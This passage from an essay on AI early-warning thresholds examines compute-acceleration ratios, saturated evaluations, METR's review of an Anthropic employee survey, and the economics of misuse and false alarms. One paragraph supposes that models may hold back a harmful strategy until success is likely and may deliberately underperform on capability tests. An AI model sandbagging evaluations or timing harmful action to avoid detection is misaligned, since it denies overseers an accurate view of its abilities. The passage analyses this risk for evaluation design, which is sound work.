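$$R = \frac{\text{slope after the breakpoint}}{\text{slope before the breakpoint}}$$

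A ratio of 1 means a steady pace, and a ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast.

The result depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint when there are few models. Take an invented series in which the breakpoint model belongs to both lines:

| Month of release | Index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 106 |
| 12 | 112 |
| 18 | 118 |
| 24 | 130 |

With the breakpoint at month 18, the slope rises from one point a month to two, so the ratio is 2. With the breakpoint at month 12, the later slope is 1.5 points a month and the ratio is 1.5. If another model then comes out at month 30 and also scores 130, the ratio for the month-18 breakpoint falls from 2 to 1, which shows that the apparent doubling came from one strong model that arrived early.

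The real figures were just as unstable. For Mythos Preview, *Section 2* of the same notes gives a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Most benchmarks in the index were also too easy for the model, which made its score uncertain. Even a reliable ratio would not have been enough to show that the threshold was met, because the threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic believes AI did not cause the Mythos jump.

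Waiting for more models makes the ratio more reliable but uses up lead time. If effective compute were growing 81-fold a year, which is twice the ninefold baseline pace on a logarithmic scale, six months of waiting for confirmation would allow as much progress as a whole year at the baseline pace. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes this doubling as a potential early warning of much faster growth in effective compute, by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. On the same scale, a thousandfold a year is only 3.1 times the baseline pace, so the lower end of that range is not far above the doubled pace.

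The overall pace can also obscure how much AI contributes. If new ideas became so hard to find that progress would halve, but AI tools doubled it again, the index would keep rising in a straight line and the ratio would stay at 1. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might well continue without accelerating. But if the obstacles then eased, the pace could double with no warning from the index. Measures of the research process, such as how quickly algorithms improve or how much a company spends on each input, would be more likely to show the dependence on AI.

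Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. In October, METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, probably due mostly to AI. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because METR used a different baseline. But METR's interval was too wide to show whether the company is above or below the threshold.

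### When the tests stop registering progress

Saturation makes a warning system fail at a particularly bad time. Once every new model passes a test, the test's alert stays on, and evaluators can no longer see how fast models are approaching the next threshold. They must then rely on judgment or build a harder test, for which they have no trend yet.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that the model had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its Risk Report that month, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

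METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Most of the tests of autonomous work had saturated, so Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

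Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%, so sixteen answers of "under 50%" don't justify calling a risk very low. Like a short pass-or-fail test, the survey had too little resolution, and adding respondents alone would not fix that.

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly, and METR objected that the original report had counted this person as a no. METR had no reason to believe anyone applied strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only on the alarming answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and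 its key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it arrived after release, too late to serve as a warning. METR recommended a larger survey with an option such as "under 1%", and more leading indicators, including algorithmic efficiency and spending on research. A test for full replacement would miss cases where AI greatly accelerates research before automating it fully, which METR argued could happen if, for instance, models ran every experiment while people chose the direction.

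Benzinga (2026) reports that six months later, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic said Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its production codebases. The company also said AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in that judgment than before because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating, but it kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low".

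The August report also used a newer test, CoBench, which is harder to saturate. It measures how often a model finds the root cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, leaving out the ones that Mythos Preview diagnoses reliably. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz gives three results:

| Model | CoBench score |
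|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (internal use only) | 62.8% |

An early-warning test should provide a score in the middle of the range, with a stated danger level above it. But these three scores don't form a trend, because Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview and scored lower. Anthropic also removed the problems Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which may explain part of Model 2's lead over it. On the general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A forecast of when a model will reach 85% would depend almost entirely on which pair of scores the forecaster chose.

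In the September system card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in an alert range on a test of running influence campaigns, the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but they were available before the model took the test, and an alert threshold gives no warning if the developer will discount it when a model reaches it.

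Of the biological tests in the same document, one has a reference point that is too low and another has a threshold that is too high. On a set of virology questions, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for experts, so the expert average no longer distinguishes between new models. In the other test, the model designs pieces of DNA that must get past the screening systems of the companies that make them. Even "low concern" requires a model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 did so for one pathogen. Because the threshold is all-or-nothing, a later model could succeed on nine and still not reach the lowest level of concern. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

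In biology, Anthropic can't say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 meets the lower threshold, which is helping a person with basic training make a known weapon, but it applies the safeguards as if the model does. This works because the safeguards already exist. The higher threshold is replacing the rare experts needed to create a new weapon. To assess that, the company still relies on expert reviewers, who rated the model's help in developing catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. No expert gave it the top score.

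### Can gradual progress still bring sudden harm?

Sceptics of early warning can accept that measured capabilities improve smoothly and still object that harm doesn't rise smoothly with them. People start to use a tool when it becomes reliable enough to be worth the trouble, and many of them may reach that point at about the same time.

Suppose an attempted break-in costs a criminal $1,000 in computation and brings in $20,000 if it works. The criminal loses an average of $200 per attempt at a 4% success rate, but makes $200 at 6%. An evaluator might put the model's two-point improvement down to noise, but it makes the attack profitable for anyone with the same costs. The number of attacks could rise from a handful to thousands within weeks.

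The objection is right about harm, but the capability can still be predicted. The break-even success rate is the cost divided by the gain, which is 5% here. An evaluator can set the capability threshold at that rate and the alert well below it. With enough attempts, an evaluator can measure a success rate of 1% and use sampling methods to follow its growth towards 5%. It would be a mistake to set the threshold at 50% simply because time horizons are usually quoted at that success rate.

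The break-even point is harder to estimate than the example suggests, because criminals' costs differ and the price of computation keeps falling. If the cost of an attempt falls to $200 after a year, the break-even rate falls to 1%, and a model that was unprofitable to misuse at 4% becomes profitable without improving. A buffer based only on the model's ability doesn't allow for this, so the developer would have to lower both thresholds as prices fall.

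Defenders also affect when the harm arrives. They may learn to stop an attack while it is still rare and unprofitable, so the real success rate stays low while the test score rises. Or the attack may become common before they have any experience with it. A developer can't tell from its evaluations which of these will happen, and that is a reason to share an alert with the people who would have to respond.

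The models' behaviour might also change abruptly. Mowshowitz expects tipping points, because a model clever enough to see the risks of a harmful strategy may not attempt it until success is likely, which could be long after it gained the ability. Nobody would then see a gradual rise in attempts. Capability tests should warn of this better than records of past behaviour, since they measure what a model can do when it tries, but they lose that advantage if the model deliberately underperforms on them.

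### The cost of false alarms

A larger buffer produces more false alarms. If developers, governments and the public learn to ignore alerts as a result, an early alert may be worse than a later one that people believe.

Whether an alert was worth acting on depends on the costs and the probability of danger at the time, not on whether the danger arrived. Suppose preparation costs $20 million and being caught unprepared would cost $500 million. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above 4%. A developer that acts at exactly that level is right to do so, even though 24 of every 25 alerts will, on average, prove unnecessary. Few organisations would tolerate that record, even if they accepted the calculation.

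Even much stronger alerts can be wrong the first few times. If each alert has an independent 30% chance of proving right, there is a 49% chance that the first two are both wrong and a 34% chance that the first three are. People could easily start ignoring an accurate warning system before its first correct alert.

Anthropic once set a threshold too low. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, would not call for those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. If a model had crossed the original threshold before this change, Anthropic would have had to either add safeguards it thought unnecessary or break its own policy.

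Graded responses make errors less harmful. An early alert can lead to a week of closer testing, a second alert to engineering work on safeguards, and only strong evidence to a halt in training. In Google's procedure, too, an alert first leads to a closer assessment. If the closer testing rules out nine of every ten alerts and takes few resources, the alert threshold can be set low without frustrating the people who respond. The lead time must then also cover the extra testing.

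Graded responses are risky because a developer can always make another assessment before acting. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants developers to need much stronger justification for changing one when a model is about to cross it, because a company in a hurry to release will find reasons to change it. A developer that keeps a threshold it has come to think too strict will face delays, but others will be able to believe its commitment.

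False-alarm rates are also hard to measure in advance, because frontier developers can't easily train comparison models that lack the ability. Howe trained such models, but they were small. A developer could instead attach a probability to each alert, such as a 30% chance of crossing the threshold before the next test, and later publish whether the crossing happened. Outsiders would then expect no crossing after about seven in ten of the 30% alerts. But with only a few alerts a year, it would take a long time to tell a good forecaster from a poor one, and the tests and models would change in the meantime.
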